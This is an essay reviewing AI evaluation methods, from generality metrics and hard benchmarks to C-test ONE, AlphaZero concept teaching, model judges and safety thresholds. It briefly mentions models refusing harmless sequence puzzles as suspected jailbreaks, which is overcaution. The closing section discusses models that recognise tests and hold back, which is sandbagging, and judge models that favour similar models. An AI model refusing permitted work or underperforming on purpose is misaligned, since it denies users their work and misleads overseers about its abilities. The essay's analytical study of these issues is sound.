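Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose that researchers stop trying to measure intelligence and measure generality instead. They argue that nobody agrees on what intelligence is, and that models with higher ARC-AGI scores are not always the ones that users prefer. They define generality as

E(M) = the average of f(t) over tasks t drawn from Q

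where f(t) is model M's performance on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q describes how often each task comes up.

They illustrate this with three engineers building robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One optimises the robot for all three sports and succeeds. Another assumes that only handball and badminton matter, so the robot fails at polo. The third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports make incompatible demands. The example shows that an engineer can aim for broad performance without believing in a general ability. That the sports have too little in common is an assumption of the example, so it doesn't show that there is no general ability.

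This definition still has the problem of weights, because Q supplies them. If 40 percent of the tasks call for the first ability in the opening example and 60 percent for the second, B is more general than A, by 63 to 60. A company can estimate Q by counting the tasks it needs done, but nobody can count all the tasks an AI system might face.

Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average can hide important differences, since one system may fail only the easiest tasks and another only the hardest. They therefore add a measure of how success is spread over levels of difficulty:

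S² = ∫ (h − m)² ψ(h) dh and Γ = 1/S

Here ψ(h) (psi) is the success rate on tasks of difficulty h, and m is the average difficulty weighted by success. S is the spread, and Γ (gamma) is generality. Γ is meant to be high for a system that succeeds reliably on tasks up to a certain difficulty and fails consistently on harder ones.

The formula doesn't do this. For a system that solves every task up to difficulty 4 and none beyond, S² is 4³ ÷ 12, or about 5.33, and Γ is about 0.43. If it solved only half of the tasks at each of those levels, Γ would rise to 0.61. A system that solved everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder would get 1.22, so the best of the three systems gets the lowest generality. Reporting a and s from the success curve would be more informative, because a shows how difficult a task the system can handle and s shows how sharply its success falls off.

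### The cost of profiles

A profile needs many more items than a total score to reach the same precision. A score of 80 percent on 200 items has a standard error of about 2.8 points. If those items cover ten abilities equally, each ability's estimate uses only 20 items and has a standard error of about 8.9 points. To get back to 2.8 points for every ability, the examiner needs 2,000 items. Careful selection can reduce the number of items needed. Zhou and colleagues got nearly the same profiles from a smaller set after removing many items with similar demands.

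More estimates also mean more chances of finding a difference that isn't real. Suppose an examiner compares two equally good systems on 18 abilities, using a test that wrongly reports a difference 5 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, there is about a 60 percent chance that at least one ability will appear to differ.

Researchers also disagree about which abilities belong in a profile, and statistical analysis alone hasn't settled the question. Zhu describes one factor analysis that found three abilities in 29 models and another that found eight in 60, and notes that the number of abilities found depends partly on the rule for deciding which factors to keep. Some researchers want to include more than abilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the demand ratings to study propensities, or what a system tends to do rather than what it can do.

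Profiles often don't show which system is better overall, which makes it hard to rank systems on a leaderboard. Someone choosing a system for a particular job may not need an overall ranking. If the job requires a score of at least 50 on both abilities, system B can do it and system A can't, even though A has the higher average.

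## Tests harder than their authors can solve

Zhou and colleagues' demand ratings stop at "5 or above", so they are a poor measure of how far two very strong systems differ. Harder items would help, but only until the examiners can no longer solve them. The examiners then have no answer key they can trust, no way to rank items by difficulty before anyone has solved them, and no room at the top of the scale to separate stronger systems. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, call this the "post-comprehension regime".

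### What examiners lose

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced 2,500 questions that subject experts wrote at the limits of human knowledge. Its makers intended it as the last academic benchmark of its kind with fixed answers. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions and found that published research directly contradicted about 29 percent of the official answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* explains that reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. In response, the exam's makers ran their own check and found errors in 18 percent, or 25 percent when they changed the rule for counting disagreement among experts.

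FutureHouse blamed the question writers' incentives. Selecting questions for difficulty can raise the share of faulty ones even if everyone works carefully. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer, and the examiners keep only the questions that current models fail. If the models solve 90 percent of the 950 sound questions, 95 of those remain. Nearly all of the 50 faulty questions remain too, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. About a third of the finished exam is then faulty, up from 5 percent of the original questions.

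Mathematics benchmarks have the same problem. FrontierMath questions can take an expert days to solve, and when Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in June 2026, it addressed errors in 42 percent of the questions.

Ranking items by difficulty normally requires that somebody has solved them. Item response theory estimates difficulty from successes and failures, and Romero and colleagues' scale uses the share of people who would succeed. If everyone fails two items, neither method can tell which is harder. People may be close to solving one and a century from solving the other, or one may have a wrong answer in the key.

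METR has said that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The success curve described earlier shows why. If its steepness is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon should solve 67 percent of eight-hour tasks, and one with a 64-hour horizon should solve 89 percent. On five such tasks, the expected difference is about one success, so a single lucky or unlucky attempt could change the estimate fourfold. More tasks lasting several days would help, but METR would first have to pay people to do them to find out how long they take.

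### Questions nobody has answered

Examiners don't need an answer key if they can recognise a correct solution. For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 unanswered questions from the Stack Exchange websites. They started with about three million, kept those at least two years old with many views and votes, and used language models and then people to remove the vague or easy ones. The topics range from mathematics to identifying a half-remembered science fiction novel.

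Experts cannot check every answer to 500 such questions, so the team built "validators", chains of prompts in which language models look for reasons to reject an answer. The team tested the validators on questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, which has an answer key. The most accurate one was right about 85 percent of the time. Its reported rates imply that only 65 of the 500 answers it judged were correct, so a validator that rejected everything would have been right 87 percent of the time. The most accurate validator passed 40 answers, of which 16 were correct, and rejected the other 49 correct ones. Some of these figures may be wrong because of errors in the exam's key.

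Validators are also a poor basis for comparing models. Several favoured answers from their own model or related ones, and the ranking of the models changed with the validator. Nie and colleagues therefore leave the final decision to people. The best model of mid-2025 passed the validator on 15 percent of the questions. Across all models, answers to 144 questions passed. Experts checked 91 of those questions and accepted answers to ten, six of them in mathematics. The rejected answers often cited references that do not exist.

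This method treats a question as hard if nobody has answered it, but some questions may have gone unanswered only because few people cared about them. The method also leaves out work that has no recognisable solution. It doesn't rank the questions by difficulty in advance, so if one model solves four and another solves six, we don't know whether the second solved harder ones.

Collections of open mathematical problems avoid some of this because mathematicians have usually tried to solve the problems. *The Endless Exam* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's collection contains 50 open problems and that a computer can check proposed solutions. Another collection lists 1,217 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, but no program marks these, so mathematicians have to read the proposed proofs. In both collections, a model that comes close to a solution gets the same score as one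 that makes no progress.

### Scores without a maximum

Zhang's own benchmark gives credit for partial progress. Each task is to construct a mathematical object that is as large or as efficient as possible, so a model can improve its result until it reaches the unknown optimum. In one task, the model designs a network with as many points as possible, in which each point has at most four links and any two points are at most five steps apart. A program can check the links and count the points even though the best possible answer is unknown.

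The score for a task of this kind is

r = a ÷ h

where a is the size of the model's object and h is the size of a reference object. For tasks that call for a small number, such as the fewest multiplications, the fraction is the other way up. The largest published network of this kind has 364 points. GPT-6 Astra, working without tools, found one with 203, so its score was about 0.56. If a model found one with 400 points, it would score 1.10 and would probably have made a discovery.

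The benchmark has 69 tasks from 14 families, and the total is the average score multiplied by 100. Astra got 92 without tools and 143 with code and web access. Claude Opus 5.5 got 180 with the same access. None of the models beat any of the 30 references taken from published work, so these totals don't show that they have gone well beyond human mathematics. Astra matched 29 of those 30 with tools, though it could have looked some of them up online. The scores above 1 all came from the other 39 tasks, for which Zhang's own search programs produced the references. Zhang acknowledges that these references may be weaker than the best published results.

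Because the scores have no maximum, a weak reference can also inflate the average. On one coding-theory task, Astra's answer was nine times as large as the reference. That task contributed 13 of Astra's 143 points, but would have contributed 1.4 if Astra had only matched the reference. The ratios don't measure difficulty either. On a problem about colouring numbers, mathematicians improved the record from 5,041 to 5,286 and later to 5,362, for scores of 1, 1.049 and 1.064. The second improvement raised the score by less than the first, but wasn't necessarily easier to find.

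Zhang's benchmark has plenty of room for higher scores. For the same colouring problem with seven colours, the proven upper limit is about eight times the best known result, although the true optimum may be much lower than that limit. Examiners can also make a task larger by changing a number in it. The method assumes that a program can check the object and that finding a better one takes ability rather than just more computing time. It does not test proving theorems, explaining results or choosing which problems are worth solving.

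### Challenge and reply

Some work, such as a long proof, can't be checked by any simple program. An examiner may be unable to verify all 50 pages of a proof, but may be able to check a particular step that somebody claims is wrong. Marro and colleagues built a benchmark on this difference.

One model writes a question and its own answer. The other models try to find errors in the answer or show that the question is ambiguous, and if any objection holds up, the question is dropped. Otherwise, another model answers the question. The model that wrote the question can accept this answer or object that it contains an error or skips a step that nobody can check. The two models may debate the objection before the remaining models vote on it. If the vote is not unanimous, people decide. An answer counts as correct if no objection to it succeeds.

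The team estimates difficulty from the results, with a version of the one-parameter item response model:

P(answer survives) = 1/(1 + exp(−(β − α − δ)))

Here β is the strength of the answering model, α is the average difficulty of the author's questions, and δ is how much harder this question is than the author's average. For β = 1.5, α = 0.5 and δ = 0.3, the chance is about 67 percent.

Eight models each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352 questions and up to 2,464 answers from the other models. People spent about 90 hours on the disputed objections. The resulting ranking correlated between .82 and .85 with rankings on three mathematics competitions. This is encouraging, but the models ranged from GPT-3.5, released in 2022, to leading systems of late 2025, and almost any reasonable test of mathematics would rank such different models in roughly the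 right order. The four strongest models ended up close together.

The team could not test what happens when models surpass all their human judges, so it used weaker models as judges instead. Even with GPT-3.5 as the judge, the ranking was almost the same. Checking an objection therefore seems to require much less ability than answering the question, at least for these questions and for errors that some model found.

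If no model finds the error in an answer, the answer counts as correct. Marro and colleagues describe correctness as relative to the critics, and suggest running the test again when better critics exist. The difficulty of the questions is also limited, because an author must answer its own question well enough to survive criticism. The test therefore has no questions beyond the ability of the strongest participant. It can show that one model leads, but not how far that model is from solving something harder.

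The method assumes that wrong answers contain an error somebody can point to. That is plausible for mathematics and programming, but a bad long-term strategy or a dull novel may have no single faulty step, so the method leaves out strategic judgment and taste.

### Consistency

Some errors show up when a model's answers contradict each other. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed testing models by looking for such contradictions. In one case, a chess program gave opposite evaluations of two equivalent positions. An examiner who plays chess badly can still tell that at least one of the evaluations was wrong.

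Suppose a model gives a 40 percent chance that someone will break a sporting record by 2030 and a 30 percent chance that someone will break it by 2035. Anyone who breaks it by 2030 has also broken it by 2035, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first. At least one of the two must be wrong by at least five percentage points. We can tell this without waiting for either year.

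Later researchers have used similar checks inside larger tests. In one of Nie and colleagues' validators, a model guesses the question from the answer alone, then compares the guess with the actual question. Marro and colleagues compared pairs of answers to the same question when nobody had shown either to be wrong. Another model classified about 4 percent of the pairs as incompatible. If those classifications are correct, at least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. Incompatible pairs were rare among the strongest models, but similar models may make the same mistake, which weakens the evidence that their answers were correct.

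Consistency checks work only if we know how the answers should be related. They can prove that a model has made an error, but passing them does not show that its answers are right. A forecaster who gives every event a 50 percent chance would pass the record check above and tell us nothing about sport. Because these checks don't measure how much a model knows, they work best alongside a method that rewards informative answers.

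### Ratings from contests

Examiners can also let systems compete against each other. Chess players have long had Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. Player A's expected score against player B is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the ratings, a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If A has 1,700 and B has 1,500, the exponent is −0.5, 10 to that power is about 0.32, and E is 1/1.32, or 0.76. After the game, A's rating changes by K × (result − E), where K sets the size of the adjustments. With K = 20, A gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat. Apart from the units, the formula for E is the one-parameter item response model with an opponent in place of an item.

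People can rate a chess program without understanding its moves, because the rules determine who won. The rating scale also has no fixed maximum, since a new program that usually beats the best one gets a higher rating. But an accurate rating requires opponents of similar strength. A player expected to score 99 percent against an opponent is rated about 800 points higher than that opponent, and one expected to score 99.9 percent is rated about 1,200 points higher. In a 50-game match against that opponent, either player would probably win nearly every game, so the results would not show which of the two is stronger.

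Like a deviation IQ, a rating describes a player's position in a group, so a 1,700 in one group can't be compared with a 1,700 in another unless some players belong to both. The formula also assumes that a single number per player predicts every result. It fails if A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

Language models rarely play games with clear winners. In Chatbot Arena, a public website, people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. These votes can reward length and style as well as correctness, and Nie and colleagues note that people may manipulate them. When the questions are too hard for voters to judge, the ratings measure how convincing the models are. Elo ratings can therefore keep distinguishing between models as they improve only if there is a reliable way to decide the winner. They also don't measure abilities that the contests don't require.

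### Sequences made from a known rule

Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but finding the two primes from their product can be extremely hard. An examiner who starts with the primes therefore has both a difficult problem and its answer. C-test ONE, Hernández-Orallo's 2026 version of the C-test, applies the same idea to sequences. The examiner starts with a rule, uses it to produce a sequence, and shows the test taker only the beginning.

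One of its items begins

yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5

The rule is to take the months in order, reverse each name, keep the first three letters of the result and add the month's number. January becomes "yraunaj", which gives "yra1". The next term, from June, is "enu6".

Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and cheap model from Google, writes the rules. The pipeline prompts it for different combinations of "retrievals", such as recalling the months, and "transformations", such as reversing a word. The model then carries out each rule several times, and the pipeline discards the item if the results differ. This makes the answer key fairly reliable, because carrying out a rule is much easier than discovering it.

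As in the original C-test, no other rule may be about as good. Checking this requires a price for each rule, which comes from a small language model that serves as the reference machine. For each word or part of a word, the model gives the probability P that it would come next:

price in bits = the sum of −log₂ P over all the parts

A phrase whose three parts have probabilities of 1/4, 1/32 and 1/8 takes 2 + 5 + 3 = 10 bits. Common phrases take fewer bits than unusual ones.

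In the main experiment, the reference machine was Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters. The shortest known description of the months rule was 128.3 bits long. A rival rule that fits the visible terms but continues differently disqualifies an item if its length is at most that of the true rule plus a margin. The margin here was 20.6 bits, roughly the length of the shortest exception clause, so that "the same rule, except for the sixth term" does not count as a serious rival. This put the limit at 148.9 bits. The rule "repeat these five terms" took 162.9 bits, and the other rivals were also over the limit, so five visible terms were enough. If a rival is too short, the examiner shows more terms.

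The last step gives the item its difficulty. A test taker who has seen the beginning of the sequence does not need the full rule, so the pipeline looks for the cheapest hint that lets the reference machine continue it:

difficulty = the minimum, over hints that work, of price + log₂(number of tokens generated)

This is a form of Levin complexity (Kt), with tokens in place of computing steps. The hint's price is calculated given the visible terms. For the months item, Qwen3-14B had to produce the next 20 terms:

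| Hint | Price in bits | Tokens generated | Correct terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3,000 | 0 |
| "nth month" | 38.4 | 6,000 | 4 |
| "Month names reversed" | 39.5 | 1,792 | 20 |
| "English month names reversed" | 44.2 | 2,496 | 20 |

The smallest successful hint was 39.5 bits, and adding log₂ of 1,792, which is 10.8, gives a difficulty of 50.3 bits. If no hint or rule works, the item is left out.

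### Twelve examinees

Of 151 generated items, 107 had a reliable sequence, 71 of those had no serious rival, and Qwen3-14B could certify 51. Hernández-Orallo gave these to twelve language models, from the very small Qwen2.5-1.5B to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model had three attempts per item and had to give the next five terms correctly.

The rank correlation between an item's difficulty and the models' success was −.79 (95 percent confidence interval −.87 to −.67). A model's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted success curve passes through one half. For the ten models that also have a value on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rankings by ability and by the index correlated at +.76. This is good convergent evidence, although a high correlation is not surprising among ten models of very different strength.

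The experiment does not show that the theory behind the complexity measure is needed. The length of the original rule in characters alone correlated −.68 with success. The difference between the correlations for the difficulty measure and the full rule's complexity (−.69) could have been due to chance. Adding the number of tokens changed the correlation by only .01. Hernández-Orallo argues that running time will matter more when items require much longer computation.

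Three Anthropic models often refused to answer, perhaps because the odd strings looked like attempts to get around their safety rules. He therefore used versions that pass a refused request to another model. About two fifths of the answers attributed to Claude Fable 5.1 seem to have come from a substitute, so its score doesn't describe that model alone. Leaving out the missing answers did not change the overall correlation.

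The test assumes that the price of a hint reflects how hard it is to find the rule. It covers only sequences, and the rules are in English and draw mostly on Western culture. It leaves out acting in an environment, dealing with others, and proving or explaining anything. The hardest items also have rather arbitrary rules. Nobody solved one that combines the colours of snooker balls with a number that the test taker has to explain by multiplying, squaring, adding digits, reversing them and sometimes halving the result. Failing to find such a rule is more like failing to break a code than failing to understand a scientific theory, which usually explains many other facts.

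### Whether the bits form a ratio scale

Hernández-Orallo presents ability in bits as a ratio scale, with a true zero and meaningful ratios. To check this, he calculated the examinees' abilities with three reference machines. On a ratio scale, changing the machine should only change the unit, like converting metres to feet. The abilities were close to proportional. Those based on the weaker Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those based on Qwen3-14B, and the fitted lines passed near zero.

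This result is necessary for the claim but does not establish it. If all three machines gave the square of some true ability, each in its own unit, their results would still be proportional to one another, but a model with twice the ability would score four times as high. The price of a hint has a true zero, as does its length in letters, but that does not make ability proportional to the price. Hernández-Orallo calls the check empirical and leaves a fuller test to future work.

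In the theory, each extra bit doubles the limit on a systematic search. A model with an ability of 140 bits would therefore handle problems with a search limit 2⁷⁰ times as large as a model with 70 bits could, and hardly anyone would call that "twice as able". There is also no evidence that the models solve sequences by such a search.

The ratio claim holds less well for individual items than for examinees. The months item took 50.3 bits with Qwen3-14B, but 113.5 with Qwen3-8B and 127.7 with a third machine, Phi-4-reasoning, because the last two needed the full rule as a hint. Another item took 66 bits with Qwen3-14B and 8 with Phi-4-reasoning. A change of unit can't explain both results. Averaging over many items hides such differences, so the examinees' ranking is much more trustworthy than the measured difficulty of any single item.

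### Difficulty beyond anyone's reach

A test for future systems needs items whose difficulty is known before anyone can solve them. GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted chance of success falls below one third at 190 bits, and the battery includes items of up to 380 bits. Hernández-Orallo calls the range between them a "supra-intelligence window". It contains only ten items, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of them in most of its attempts. With so few items, the model's true success rate in that range could be anywhere from 3 to 56 percent.

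Difficulty also predicts success less well among harder items. In the upper half of the battery, above 101 bits, difficulty correlated −.48 with the success of the six strongest models. If nobody solves any item above some level, no correlation can be calculated there, so no result yet supports the claim that a 350-bit item is harder than a 250-bit one.

The difficulty rating is an upper limit because the pipeline may have missed a hint that takes fewer bits. In the months example, it rated the hint "Months spelled backwards" at 37.2 bits but never tried it. The difference there is only a couple of bits, but a hard item may have a shortcut that reduces its difficulty far more. One item, rated at 200.7 bits, is a sequence of chemical elements in which two numbers are repeatedly doubled. The test takers saw 60 terms, by which point the sequence had begun to repeat in blocks. Anyone who noticed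 the repetition could give the next five terms without finding the rule. A systematic search might also take far longer than a good guess, and the theory doesn't rule out a future model that guesses well.

Even if an item proves much easier than its difficulty rating suggests, the examiner still knows the correct continuation, because the item was generated from a known rule. The ratings are best treated as predictions. If later models begin to solve the 200-bit items well before the 300-bit ones, the predictions will have held in a range where nobody could check them in 2026.

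## Abilities that humans cannot observe or describe

C-test ONE starts from known rules, so the examiner can say exactly what a successful test taker has worked out. For some other abilities, people can check a system's results but can't explain how it gets them. Sometimes people can learn to do part of what the system does, and perhaps to describe it. A system may also have an ability that nobody notices, because no task has called for it or because its output doesn't look special. Each case allows different evidence, and an ability can move from one case to another as people study it.

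### Checking a result without explaining it

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo had estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would make that move, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest that the move reflected some general idea about such positions, but nobody has yet worked out what that idea was.

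As with chess programs, game results show how well AlphaGo plays, even if nobody can explain its moves. A later version, AlphaGo Master, won all its games against the leading human players in 2017. A few months later it lost 89 to 11 to its successor, AlphaGo Zero, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185 and notes that no human player has exceeded 3,900. By the Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

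A program can win despite a bad move, so winning the game doesn't show that move 37 was good. To find out, researchers could have strong programs play many games from that position, half with move 37 and half with the move a person would have chosen. If move 37 won more often, they would know it was better against those opponents, but not why. Without an explanation, they could hardly predict which other positions call for a similar move.

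### Learning from the machine

Since 2017, when comparable software became publicly available, human Go players have increasingly chosen the moves it would choose. *Computers and chess masters* describes research by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of players' decisions rose by about two percentage points within two years. The software was probably the cause, because players serving in the Korean Army, who had no access to it, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

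However, a player can copy a move without understanding it. To test for understanding, researchers have to present new positions that call for the same idea, as in the transfer tests used with animals. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) did this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations.

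Earlier researchers looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that people already use and found many, as *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports. Schut and colleagues looked for ideas that people lack. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. For each position, they compared AlphaZero's chosen line of play with worse lines from its search.

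As the network processes a position, it produces thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. The team looked for a list of weights v that gives the preferred line a higher score at every step. In simplified form,

v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for the preferred line and a worse one, and the dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose the activations are (3, 1, 2) for the preferred line and (1, 1, 4) for the other. The weights (1, 0, 0) give scores of 3 and 1, so the first activation may reflect something that AlphaZero was trying to increase. The team favoured lists with few non-zero weights and treated each list as a possible concept. Nobody had to name the concept beforehand.

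They then filtered the candidates in two steps:

- For teachability, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. As a control, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
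- For novelty, they tried to reconstruct each list of weights from the main patterns of activation in grandmasters' games, and then from those in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1 percent of those remaining.

Out of 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both steps. A pattern that passes the novelty filter is less typical of human games, but players may still know the idea and seldom get a chance to use it.

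One of the resulting puzzles shows how subtle the ideas can be. A grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn left Black's king vulnerable, so White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. That sacrifice would have lost the game if the pawn had not moved.

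### What the four grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
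| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The last entry may be a misprint for 7 of 16, because Schut and colleagues give that grandmaster's gain as 6 percentage points. Overall, the grandmasters' share of correct answers rose from 25 percent to about 46 percent. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small, because the changes must be whole numbers of puzzles, and no set of 13 changes that fits the other figures has a standard error below about 0.3. Even with a standard error of 0.3, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the gain, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

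The team describes no control group for the grandmasters. After seeing AlphaZero's solutions, the players may have learned to look for strange moves in general, rather than the specific concept being taught. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it less likely with players who already search routinely for unobvious ideas. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and then tried the same final puzzles. The team used that kind of control for the machine student, but recruiting enough world champions to do the same with people would be hard.

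The study also can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the teachability filter favoured concepts that are easy to learn. It removed ideas that a weaker network could not learn from a small set of examples, and people would probably struggle with many of those too. The method had already excluded ideas that don't appear as a simple weighted sum of activations. Because the student was a network, passing the filter doesn't guarantee that people can grasp a concept, but the grandmasters probably did better than they would have on a random sample of AlphaZero's ideas.

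Within those limits, this is some evidence that people can learn to use an idea taken from a machine. The evidence comes from a game with clear rules and a reliable winner. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* calls games a rare example of machine-discovered strategies shaping how people solve problems.

### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples, without names or explanations of the concepts. Schut and colleagues tried to describe one concept in words but warned that they might not have captured it fully. They also noted that any description in ordinary language will resemble ideas people already have.

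Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for machines' concepts because they think that using the nearest human name encourages people to overlook the differences. Their example is OpenAI's "sentiment neuron" from 2017, a single unit in a network whose activity roughly followed whether a text was positive or negative. The name suggests that the unit represents sentiment as people understand it, although the two may differ systematically. A new label would remind researchers to look for those differences.

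A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. Hewitt and colleagues add a new word to the model's vocabulary and adjust only that word's numbers, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever nobody uses the word. The training examples are requests containing the word, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They tried this with Gemma, a language model from Google:

- To teach a word for keeping to a length, they asked for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma never met these limits in their test without the new word, and met them much more often with it.
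- To teach a word for variety, they trained it on answers that differed from earlier ones. They then asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Gemma mostly guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20 percent chance of having found a randomly chosen number. Guessing at random gives 69 percent after just 10 guesses. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.
- To learn a word from the model, they had Gemma score its own answers and trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma gave them an average score of 3.8. When they asked for the opposite, the average was 3.2.

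Only the word for Gemma's idea of a good answer passed a concept from the model to people. The difference in scores was modest, partly because Gemma gave most answers a 4 out of 5. Still, when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good" in this sense, Gemma refused, and refusals were often among the answers it scored lowest. However, the team knew from the start that the word stood for Gemma's own scores, so the test doesn't show that a new word can convey an idea people lack.

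Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful even if existing words can describe any new concept at length, because long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. A short word such as "house" combines easily, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse". They accept that having a word for a concept is not the same as understanding it. New words should therefore be most useful for discussing concepts that people have begun to learn from examples.

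### Abilities that nobody notices

Nobody can give an example of an ability that is still unnoticed, but researchers sometimes discover surprising behavior by accident. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers trained a new word that made Gemma answer in a single sentence, then asked Gemma for synonyms, and one of its suggestions was "lack". *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) reports that asking for "a lack answer" made Gemma's responses much shorter. This is more a quirk in how Gemma interprets a word than an ability, but nobody testing for brevity would have thought to try it.

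*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warned that models sometimes have capabilities that researchers don't know about, and gave this as one reason not to rely only on tests of behaviour. Researchers usually name an ability before they test for it. A profile with 18 scales omits any ability that nobody has written a scale for, and a researcher who searches a chess network for "king safety" will find only that concept.

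Researchers can find signs that a system has unfamiliar concepts without first labeling those concepts. Before extracting any concepts, Schut and colleagues counted the independent directions in which AlphaZero's activations varied, as a rough indication of how many concepts were present. In one late layer, they found 7,857 directions for human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's own games. These counts don't show what the additional directions represent or whether they are useful. The team also knew to look at chess because AlphaZero was already beating everyone at it, and researchers studying a general-purpose system may have no such clue.

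### Strange outputs and similar judges

People can also notice an unfamiliar output and misinterpret it. In the second game of his 1997 match against Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov was so surprised by the computer's subtle play that he accused IBM's team of cheating, and he maintained the charge for nearly 20 years. Examiners may similarly mistake a strange answer for an error. They may also make the opposite mistake and assume that a very strong system has a deep reason for everything it does. In chess, they can play on from the position and see who wins, but they have no similarly quick way to check a strange business plan.

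Examiners who can't judge an answer themselves may ask another AI model to do it. In Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, the concern is that such judges favour models similar to themselves. The team measured similarity by how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce. The simplest version of such a measure is

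k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of the questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81 percent and both wrong on 1 percent, so they will agree on 82 percent by chance. If they actually agree on 91 percent, k is the agreement above chance, 0.09, divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, 0.18, which gives 0.5. Goel and colleagues' own measure also takes into account which wrong answers the models prefer and how strongly.

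In one study, nine models judged the answers of 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of .84. Part of the reason is that accurate models tend to resemble capable judges. But correlations between .35 and .65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy on a multiple-choice version of the questions. One judge, from the Qwen family, marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51 percent against 41).

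A judge model that has learned the same falsehood as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as right, even if it doesn't recognise that the two are related. It may also reject a correct answer that relies on information the judge lacks. Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved, though the models they tested are now old.

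### Success, failure and safety thresholds

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can establish a lower bound on a system's abilities but not an upper bound. If a model breaks into a test server without cheating or help, the result shows that it can do so under those conditions. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have had poor instructions, had the wrong tools, or recognised the test and held back.

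A model may also fail every attempt by chance, even if it can sometimes do the task. If it fails 100 independent attempts, we can be 95 percent confident only that its success rate is below about 3 percent. At a rate of 3 percent, it would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in another 100 attempts. The 3 percent limit also applies only to the same kind of task with the same tools and instructions.

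This matters for safety thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. A developer may add safeguards once tests demonstrate a dangerous ability, or may keep them until there is good evidence that the ability is absent. The first policy gives a developer in a hurry little reason to test well, because weak testing makes a model look safe. Under the second, weak testing leaves the safeguards in place, but some harmless models will remain restricted.

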